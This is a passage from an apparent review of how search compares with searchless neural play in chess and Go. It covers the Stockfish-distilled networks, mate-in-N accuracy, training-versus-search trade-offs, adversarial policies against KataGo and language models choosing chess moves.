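DeepMind's own network plays without search and is still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In this tournament it is rated 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move. Stockfish's rating rises to 2935 when it spends about the same total time, 1.5 seconds, on a single search of the whole position. This is probably because a single search can drop bad moves early, while the labeling procedure gave every move equal time. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

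### How the gain depends on the search and the network

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured one network over a much wider range of searches. The network has only 6.3 million parameters and learned from self-play in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics cards. Its ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on Stockfish's search, so they are not comparable with DeepMind's.

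| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of about 50 points, and the rating at 100 searches was 128 points lower when measured against a second opponent. Even so, the first hundred searches clearly add more than the next 99,900. The two largest searches also evaluated several positions in parallel, which can make a search less efficient and may account for some of the flattening.

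More search does not easily make up for a weak network. Braun trained a student with about 470,000 parameters, a thirteenth as many as its teacher. With 100,000 searches per move, the student reached a rating of 2873, roughly the level its teacher reached with 1,000. If the computation per search is proportional to the number of parameters, the student used about seven times as much computation per move as its teacher.

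Search added less to a stronger network, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Schultz and colleagues trained only on board games. The model lists the legal moves and gives each one a value, so it can play without a search program. On a third rating scale, it reached 2923 this way, 2988 with 100 search simulations and 3209 with 2,000. It gained less than Braun's network partly because it already evaluates every legal move before search begins, whereas Braun's network started from a single policy pass.

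Search also helped the model in other games. It added about 320 points in Chess960 (chess with the pieces' starting squares shuffled), 400 in Connect Four and 335 in Hex. The Connect Four and Hex figures are somewhat too high, because the players without search used a cruder method of reading the model's values, which lowered playing strength by about 50 points in chess.

Search helps only if the network's evaluations are good enough to guide it. Ye and colleagues added 100 simulations to small networks trained on 100,000 games. The policy network was rated 1467 alone and 1469 with search. The value network was much weaker, at 1078, so the search relied on evaluations worse than the policy it was supposed to correct.

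Their own design, DiffuSearch, reached 1995 with the same number of parameters and no search tree. During training, it learned to predict the next four moves Stockfish would play for both sides, and the positions between them. When it plays, it fills in this sequence from blank over 20 passes, keeping the predictions it is most confident about and revising the rest. Attention connects the whole sequence, so a later position can change the choice of the first move. Predicting the positions was essential. In tests with less data, the version that predicted both moves and positions chose Stockfish's move 41% of the time, compared with 22% for a plain policy network and 15% for a version that predicted only moves.

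DiffuSearch replaces the search tree with a single predicted line of play, which takes 20 passes through the network to generate. Its success shows that a weak network can gain more from learning to predict how the game will continue than from a small search. The study didn't include a strong network, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well for one.

### Accuracy falls as the mate gets longer

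Forced mates can be used to test where play without search fails, because their length is known exactly. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's BT4 network, choosing moves by policy, on 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and on 4,465 positions with a mate in five. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Mate in | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
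|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Some of this decline occurs because a longer mate requires more correct moves. The last column roughly corrects for this by estimating how often the network finds the first move. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the new position is about as hard as the other mates in four, the network solves it 77.2% of the time, so it must find the first move in about 58.0/77.2 = 75% of cases. The first move also gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

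BT4 may start many of these mates in five without having computed how they end, which would help explain a score as high as 75%. The first move of a long mate is often a natural attacking move, and the evidence for look-ahead in a related Leela network fades at the solver's fourth move.

### A limit of depth or of training

The failures may occur because the network has too few layers to follow a long line, or because its training taught it to prefer other moves.

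Some failures are unrelated to depth. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of checkmate rose to 91.7%. Switching off an internal feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar bias in a smaller Leela network, whose last layers often replace a winning move with a safer one. Even the shallowest search would correct the error in Lin's example, because under the rules of chess the queen's move ends the game.

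Miłosz and colleagues test the second explanation more broadly in their fine-tuning experiment. They reward the moves that work for a player without search, which addresses the mismatch between imitating a search and playing without one.

In their method, BT4 plays against itself, with one policy pass per move. The value output v estimates the expected score for the player to move, from 0 to 1. After each move, the program computes

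advantage = (1 - v after the move) - v before the move.

The opponent's expected score is subtracted from 1 because the opponent is now to move. If v was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's expected score is now 0.40, the advantage is (1 - 0.40) - 0.50 = +0.10. Training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This process can only reward moves that the network tries. Without a restraint, the network soon put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty that becomes large when the network gives almost no probability to a move that the original BT4 rated as promising. The original policy was trained on visit counts from a search, so it is a fairly good guide to which moves are worth trying.

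Training lasted 2,000 steps and used about two million positions. The highest-rated version gained the 17 Elo points mentioned earlier, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.1%. It avoided about a sixth of the original errors with the same number of layers, so at least those errors were not due to a lack of depth.

The researchers also looked at which errors fine-tuning corrects. On 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of these the right move was its second choice. Fine-tuned versions corrected 29% of the errors in which the right move had ranked second and none of the 186 in which it had ranked sixth or lower.

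Two of their examples show different kinds of failure. In one, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. BT4's policy ranked it third, but its value output gave the position after the sacrifice a 100% expected score, against at most 62% for the alternatives. Evaluating the position after each legal move with the value network would have found it. In the other, a knight sacrifice wins, but the value output scored it at 3%, lower than the moves that lose. Finding it would have required a deeper search or a better evaluation.

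The near misses suggest that much of the loss comes from how the network ranks the moves it already rates highly. The rest could be due to depth, limited capacity or the short fine-tuning run. Separating these causes would require training networks with different numbers of layers on the same data and comparing their accuracy on mates of each length. The depth experiment by Ruoss and colleagues used small networks and did not separate the puzzles by length.

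### What puzzle accuracy measures

Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of BT4 on puzzle solutions alone, for the same number of steps as the self-play versions. It lost 258 rating points, but it improved most on hard puzzles (rated 2400 or more), where its accuracy rose from 60% to 68%. No self-play version exceeded 63% on these puzzles.

The same 15 layers could solve many more hard puzzles after a little training, which is further evidence that depth was not the main limit. The loss of playing strength is less surprising, since every puzzle has a winning move. Training only on puzzles leaves out positions where the best choice is to improve a piece and wait. It also doesn't teach the network to reach good positions or defend bad ones.

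Puzzle accuracy did not reliably indicate playing strength in the self-play versions either. One had the best puzzle accuracy of its group, 94.9%, but was no stronger than the original network. Another used a very strong version of a standard method that pushes a network to spread its probability over all legal moves. It still solved 83% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original.

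The same problem appears in the DeepMind tournament when different kinds of player are compared. AlphaZero with search and the large DeepMind network solved almost the same share of puzzles, 95.6% and 95.4%, but AlphaZero was 171 points stronger. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a useful measure of tactical skill but not of strategic skill, in the sense of choosing well over a whole game. Comparing players by puzzles alone can make search look less valuable than it is.

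### Trading training for search

Amortization uses more computation in training to reduce the computation needed during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate of this exchange in Hex. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages. To find the rate, he tested versions trained on the 9 by 9 board, varying the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

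On the steep part of the curve, ten times as much training computation raised playing strength by about 500 Elo points. It also let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. This held even when the search was reduced to a single position, which is close to play without search.

Suppose a network needs to search 225 positions to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training it needs a fifteenth as many, or 15, and with a hundred times the training it needs one. In general, replacing a search of S positions takes about S^0.85 times as much training, so replacing a search of 400 positions, the size used in the DeepMind tournament, would take about 160 times as much.

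Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many moves the network will play. If the original training took as much compute as a billion network evaluations, training a hundred times longer takes as much as another 99 billion. It saves 224 evaluations per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 440 million moves. This assumes that an evaluation takes the same compute in both cases, but the best way to use more training compute is often to train a larger network, which needs more compute per evaluation.

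Jones had thought that play required much less computation than training, so he was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. On reflection, he decided that the key difference is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might encounter.

Later work supports the general pattern but gives little reason to treat Jones's number as a constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found that strength grew with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the trade-off in board games as a clear scaling trend, but says evidence for a similar law in language models was still limited.

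Braun's results suggest that no single rate of exchange between training and search would hold for chess. Jones's figures imply that a search ten times larger added about 425 points in Hex. Braun's chess network gained a similar amount, 469 points, between 100 and 1,000 searches, but only 137 between 10,000 and 100,000. Unless the returns to training shrink at the same pace, replacing the last part of a long search should take much less training than replacing the first. Hex on a 9-by-9 board is also small enough for Jones's best players to match a program that plays perfectly. Chess networks are far from perfect play, so it remains unknown how much training one would need to play as well without search as it does with 400 simulations.

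## Unfamiliar positions and opponents who probe for weaknesses

Most of the ratings and puzzle scores so far come from positions like those in the training data, against opponents who had not prepared for the network. A network that learned from examples could play well under those conditions but poorly outside them. Researchers have tested a chess network on kinds of positions that never occurred in its training, and they have trained opponents solely to beat one Go program.

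### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a policy network to predict Stockfish's best move in the ChessBench positions. The network had 270 million parameters, the same size as DeepMind's largest. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions, less than half a percent of the data, that can arise only after a pawn promotes. In these positions, a player has more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same color.

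They then tested the network on positions of this kind and on stranger ones, including the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. In the most extreme positions, White had two to four rooks and as many as 15 knights against a bare king. No outside program filtered out illegal moves.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
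| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of the rules carried over well to the unusual puzzles. It made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose their own king. It correctly handled the other 338 positions with a pin. The network must have learned how each piece moves more or less independently of what else is on the board.

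Move quality is harder to judge, because a move can differ from Stockfish's and still be good. Even two versions of Stockfish with different settings agreed on only about 63% of ordinary positions, so the network's 56% is close to the most one could expect. Puzzles are the fairest comparison, since they have only one good move. The network completely solved 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unusual ones, a small drop. The 30% figures for extra pieces and same-colored bishops probably exaggerate the decline, because a player with three queens often has many ways to win.

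The top-ten figure for Chess960 is less impressive than it looks. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and Stockfish rarely rates more than about 12 of them as worth playing. A random choice among those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The network also stuck to familiar openings. It pushed the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish did so in 28% and varied its choice with the arrangement of the pieces.

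### Whole games under changed conditions

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest skill levels, which add random errors to its search. The tournaments covered standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. Stockfish cannot play Horde, so they used a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish, for those games.

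| Game | Legal moves | Score against the engines | Place among six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

In Chess960 the network still followed the rules but was considerably weaker against the same engines. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides and the network took over in the middle of the game, so unfamiliar openings alone don't explain the drop.

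On Lichess, by contrast, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard one. The researchers suggest that people also depend on memorized openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position. That is plausible, but the Lichess ratings are weak evidence for it. The opponents were people in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones, and bots in the rest.

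This network is also far weaker than DeepMind's and the Leela project's networks, so its results may not hold for them. Like DeepMind's network, it can't detect repetitions. On Lichess, 41% of its fast standard games ended in draws, which the researchers attribute largely to repetition. An opponent who knew this could aim for a draw by repetition whenever the network was winning.

### Measuring how exploitable a player is

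Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, the amount a player's opponent could gain by learning the player's strategy and choosing the best possible reply. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that, for two players, comes to

e = ½ × [(gain from player 1's best reply) + (gain from player 2's best reply)].

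Each gain is the increase over what that player already earns, with the other's strategy held fixed. Suppose two people always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss -1. They tie every time, but either could gain 1 by switching to paper, so e = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If both choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain anything and e = 0. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player benefits from changing strategy alone.

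Both players in chess and Go can see the whole position, so a perfect player would not need to randomize. But if an imperfect player always makes the same move in the same position, anyone who beats it once can win again by repeating the game.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games, and Go has about 10^172 positions. They therefore freeze a player and train an opponent against it. The opponent's results give a lower bound on the player's exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more often.

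### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) probed KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, for weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). KataGo learned from self-play using AlphaZero's method. Its policy network alone plays at about the level of Europe's top 100 players, and with 128 simulations per move, KataGo is already superhuman.

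The attacker, called the adversary, could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained much like AlphaZero, with two changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's policy network to choose KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger versions with more search.

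A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used only eight simulations per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A handwritten rule against early passing stopped the trick completely.

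When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against KataGo with that rule, the adversary learned a more durable strategy. It places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, which leaves KataGo's stones in a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, sometimes until one move before.

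| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they are rough. At 10 million simulations, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. But people can copy its method. Another researcher, a Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against the server's top-ranked bot without computer assistance. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

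### Why search repairs only some of the damage

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information around the ring and so counts the same liberties more than once. It would then evaluate the ring as safe no matter how few liberties it has. In experiments consistent with this general picture, Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing the color of a single stone breaks the ring and sharply changes KataGo's evaluation, even though the best moves and who is winning stay the same.

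Tree search inherits this error from the network that guides it, and can correct it only when it explores far enough to reach the capture. In ten positions where KataGo had made the decisive mistake with about 1,600 simulations, it found a correct move in eight when it ran 500,000.

An adversary trained against more search learns to set deeper traps. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape in games against light search, and 8.4 moves after it in games against 10 million simulations. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

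### Attempts at defense

In December 2022 Wu had KataGo begin a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. Within months the original adversary won only 6% of games against the network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense over a longer period and tried two others. In one, a nine-round arms race, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The table shows how new adversaries performed.

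| Defended player | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Attack's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
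| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It would then capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and receives a list of the moves the rule prohibits.

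The nine rounds gave some protection, since the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. They also made KataGo weaker. The original beat the defended version in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. The defense did not generalize well to the new rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside, though these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

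The remaining defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the flaw came from convolution's focus on neighboring points. The transformer needed far more search to reach top human level, and with 65,536 simulations it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained further against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

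Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary still beat the purely convolutional network 70% of the time, so self-play can't be the only cause of this weakness. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks lost 24% of its games. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, a test that every earlier defense failed.

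### Bad judgment or a fixed target

Amortized judgment could be the cause of these failures, with search able to correct them only partly. Or they could happen to any player that never changes, because an opponent can train against it for as long as necessary.

The chess results favor the first explanation. None of the opponents in Chess960 had trained against the network, yet its strength fell relative to engines that search. In Go, a human can use the same plan against many programs because they all misjudge rings, which would be surprising if the adversary had merely memorized one program's replies. Search also increases the computation needed for an attack. The ring adversary first beat KataGo playing without search after 164 days of computation on one graphics card, while the version that beat KataGo playing with heavy search took 2,223 days. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*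 (2026) reports a similar benefit in a card game. Two agents that were almost equal in direct play differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The paper attributes the difference to search, though it made only one training run per agent.

Other results depend on the target staying fixed. Attackers given new training broke every defense that researchers tested against them, and the attacks were partly specific to their victims. After the ring adversary adapted to the defended KataGo, its win rate against the original fell from 97% to 56%. Training against more varied opponents may help, but it has not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained in a league of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but people could beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics.

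Every imperfect player that never changes has some losing line, so an attack on a fixed target exists. This doesn't explain why such a weak opponent can win, or why KataGo makes mistakes that amateurs avoid. Those facts point to gaps in what the network learned, and the adversary learns to steer the game into them. Search makes the gaps harder to reach but does not remove them. A human who lost to the ring once or twice would learn to watch for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defense, in which the program and the adversary both keep training, but they did not test it.

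None of these experiments attacked a searchless chess network. The Go results suggest that such a network would be easier to exploit than the same network with search, though chess may have no weakness as easy to set up as the ring in Go.

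## Language models choosing chess moves

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from ordinary text. Some of that text is about chess, and some consists of recorded games. Unlike a chess network, a language model can also write before it answers, so the same model may rely on recognition in one test and on something closer to planning in another. Four test conditions are therefore worth keeping apart:

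- an immediate answer, the one-shot choice defined earlier
- a short text before the move, up to about a thousand tokens (words or word fragments)
- long written reasoning, often around ten thousand tokens
- tools, meaning outside programs that show the model the board, list the legal moves or check its choice, which can be combined with any of the other three.

### Continuing the record of a game

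In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of holding a conversation. Users soon discovered that it could play chess. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess through a small program. The program gave the model a record of the game so far, under a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and played the move the model predicted next. The model wrote only the move, which takes a few tokens, so this was close to a one-shot choice. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves.

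Ruoss and colleagues also gave the model the full game record. It solved 66.5% of their puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess. Even the team's smallest chess network did much better on both measures.

Predicting the next move in a game record differs somewhat from trying to win. When Carlini began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king in reply. This is a terrible move, but people often answer the Bongcloud that way. Carlini also used a program to construct legal but absurd games that led to the same positions as existing chess puzzles. The model did only about half as well with these records as with the original ones. He suggests that the strange moves may have led it to predict the moves of weak players, or that it may have failed to track where the pieces were. DeepMind's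 network takes only the current position as input, so it would have chosen the same move whichever game led there.

Many later chat models played worse. Ruoss and colleagues did not test GPT-4 because Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight reported that most language models were terrible at chess, with the old completion model as the exception. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes Dynomight's eventual explanation, which is mainly about format. A good move is a natural continuation of a game record, but much less so when the record is part of a conversation.

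GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as the older model after two changes to its prompt. The new prompt included three example positions with legal replies and had GPT-4o repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. The repeated moves contain no analysis, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the necessary knowledge but failed to use it in the usual chat format.

Training data probably matters too. According to an OpenAI paper that Willison quotes, GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then.

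### The same model with and without written text

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of immediate answers with answers given after a short written text. Language models played one another in several modes. In "bullet" mode, the program rejected any answer that contained reasoning. In "blitz" mode, the same model could write some reasoning first. The models received the position as a line of text, the last ten moves and, for the results in the table, a list of the legal moves. In a separate test with 1,000 fixed positions, Liu and colleagues counted how often a model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves.

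| Player | Rating, immediate answer | Rating, optional text | Top-three moves, immediate answer | Top-three moves, optional text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1583 | 1686 | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not given | 1654 | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1382 | 1553 | 18.8% | not given |
| Qwen3-235B | 1369 | 1483 | 17.8% | 24.9% |
| Random legal moves | 1524 | | 14.8% | |

Three models were rated both with and without writing text before each move, and all three rated higher with it, by 103 to 171 points. But each rating has a margin of error of roughly 100 points or more, and GPT-4.1 chose moves about equally well in the fixed positions either way, so its higher rating may be partly luck. Writing seems to have helped the weaker models more.

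Two of the three models that answered immediately are rated below a player that picks legal moves at random. In the fixed positions, these models chose slightly better moves than the random player, so bad moves alone don't explain their low ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that models rated below the random player lose mainly by forfeit, after failing to give a legal move in the required format.

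Long reasoning made a larger difference, though only for some models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, chose a top-three move in 58.7% of the fixed positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, did so in 37.6%. On about 1,000 Lichess puzzles, o3 solved 55.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0% and GPT-4.1 7.2%. None of the language models could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates amateur players and solved 74.6% of the same puzzles.

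GPT-4.1 is much newer than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, yet it solved about a ninth as many puzzles. The puzzle sets were different, but the gap is so wide that the input probably matters too. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received the complete game, while GPT-4.1 received a description of the board, which is much rarer in ordinary text.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, found an even wider gap between reasoning models and others. They had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Before each move, a model could use tools to see the board and list the legal moves, but it received no record of the game. On average, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the 29 others won 0.7%.

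Most of this gap comes from breaking the test's rules rather than from choosing bad moves. The non-reasoning models lost 71.9% of their games this way, for example by repeatedly giving invalid replies, and the random player checkmated them in only 2.8%. GPT-4o made none of these procedural errors but still seldom checkmated the random player. It drew 27 of its 30 games, most of which must have run to the limit of 100 moves.

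A cleaner comparison uses one reasoning model, o4-mini, at two levels of reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the model's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Blunders made up 11.2% of o4-mini's moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The extra reasoning probably caused the improvement, although the two versions also reached different positions. Both versions used written reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well o4-mini would play without it.

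Even the stronger reasoning models were weak players. Against an engine with adjustable strength, o3 at low effort reached a rating of about 758, on a scale based on the website Chess.com.

### Long reasoning on puzzles

A later comparison seems to show what long reasoning adds. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 900 puzzles and scored only the first move. Each puzzle came with a list of the pieces and their squares and a list of legal moves, to make sure the models could read the position. The four difficulty levels had 100 puzzles each, and the other 500 covered 20 tactical themes.

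| Model | Average tokens | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12,193 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-chat | 925 | 52% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,182 | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,668 | 37% | 31% | 29% | 19% | 30.1% |

GPT-5 wrote 13 times as much as gpt-5-chat and solved twice as many puzzles. Differences in training could account for some of the gap, because gpt-5-chat is a separate model, not GPT-5 with reasoning turned off. It also wrote 925 tokens on average, so the test compares long reasoning with several paragraphs of text rather than with an immediate answer. *ChessQA* (2025), a broader set of chess questions, has the same limitation, since GPT-5 used about 9,100 tokens per question and its non-reasoning counterpart used about 1,200.

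Writing more text does not guarantee a better move. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly as many puzzles as GPT-5 with about a quarter of the tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used three times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro and solved fewer than half as many puzzles. Reasoning in text only helps if the model keeps track of the pieces and can judge the positions it reaches. *ChessQA* reports that losing track of the board is a severe problem in the models' reasoning. Long reasoning also helped GPT-5 less on the hardest puzzles, where its lead over gpt-5-chat fell from 43 percentage points to 13.

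Lichess puzzles are public, so models may have been trained on some of them. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this problem with 100 new positions. A program begins each game with six random moves by each side and then lets Stockfish continue at reduced strength. Afterward, full-strength Stockfish searches for positions where the player missed the single best move. The program discards most positions where the best move is obvious, such as one that captures an undefended piece. The language model receives only a one-line text description of the position and submits one move.

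When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model scored as high as 40%. In October 2026 it released a second version, which fixes problems with how the test collected and graded answers, and reran the models. It describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones. A model can use up to a million tokens on each puzzle, so the test measures long reasoning and provides almost no evidence of how well a model chooses a move without it.

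Five human players also tried a random sample of 20 puzzles each.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

With 20 puzzles per player, each correct answer is worth five percentage points, so these figures give only a rough idea of how hard the test is. The sampled puzzles were also somewhat harder than the full set, as the models' average score on them was 5.4 points lower.

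Recent models play whole games much better than o3 did. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, both at a high reasoning level. They had each model play 32 games against engines of different strengths and tied the ratings to the Lichess scale. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

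### When familiar moves become blunders

A language model could choose good moves in standard chess by calculating or by having seen many similar positions. Atomic chess, a variant in which a capture also destroys pieces on neighboring squares, can help distinguish between these explanations. It has the same notation and starting position, but a capture that wins a rook in standard chess may also destroy the player's own queen in atomic chess.

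Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the best move under standard rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules, and Co and Konuganti measured how much each move reduced the chance of winning. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

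The models have surely seen far fewer atomic games than standard ones, so some of the extra loss could reflect a lack of training. However, the difference was hidden in positions that Co and Konuganti had not selected for a conflict between the two sets of rules. This suggests that the problem is specifically the models' tendency to choose familiar moves. It also means that the ratios don't apply to ordinary atomic games, where the familiar move is often still playable.

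Co and Konuganti found more direct evidence in the written reasoning, where models repeatedly worked out correctly why a move fails under atomic rules and then played it anyway. The searchless network that Mészáros and colleagues tested likewise stuck to familiar openings in Chess960. Unlike that network, language models can write out a refutation, but doing so doesn't always stop them from playing a familiar move.

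### Training language models on chess puzzles

Several groups have tried to improve language models by training them further on chess. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many puzzles and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Tang and colleagues report that earlier work by Hwang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from this method. They suggest that the models started out too weak, solving puzzles so rarely that they got almost no rewards to learn from.

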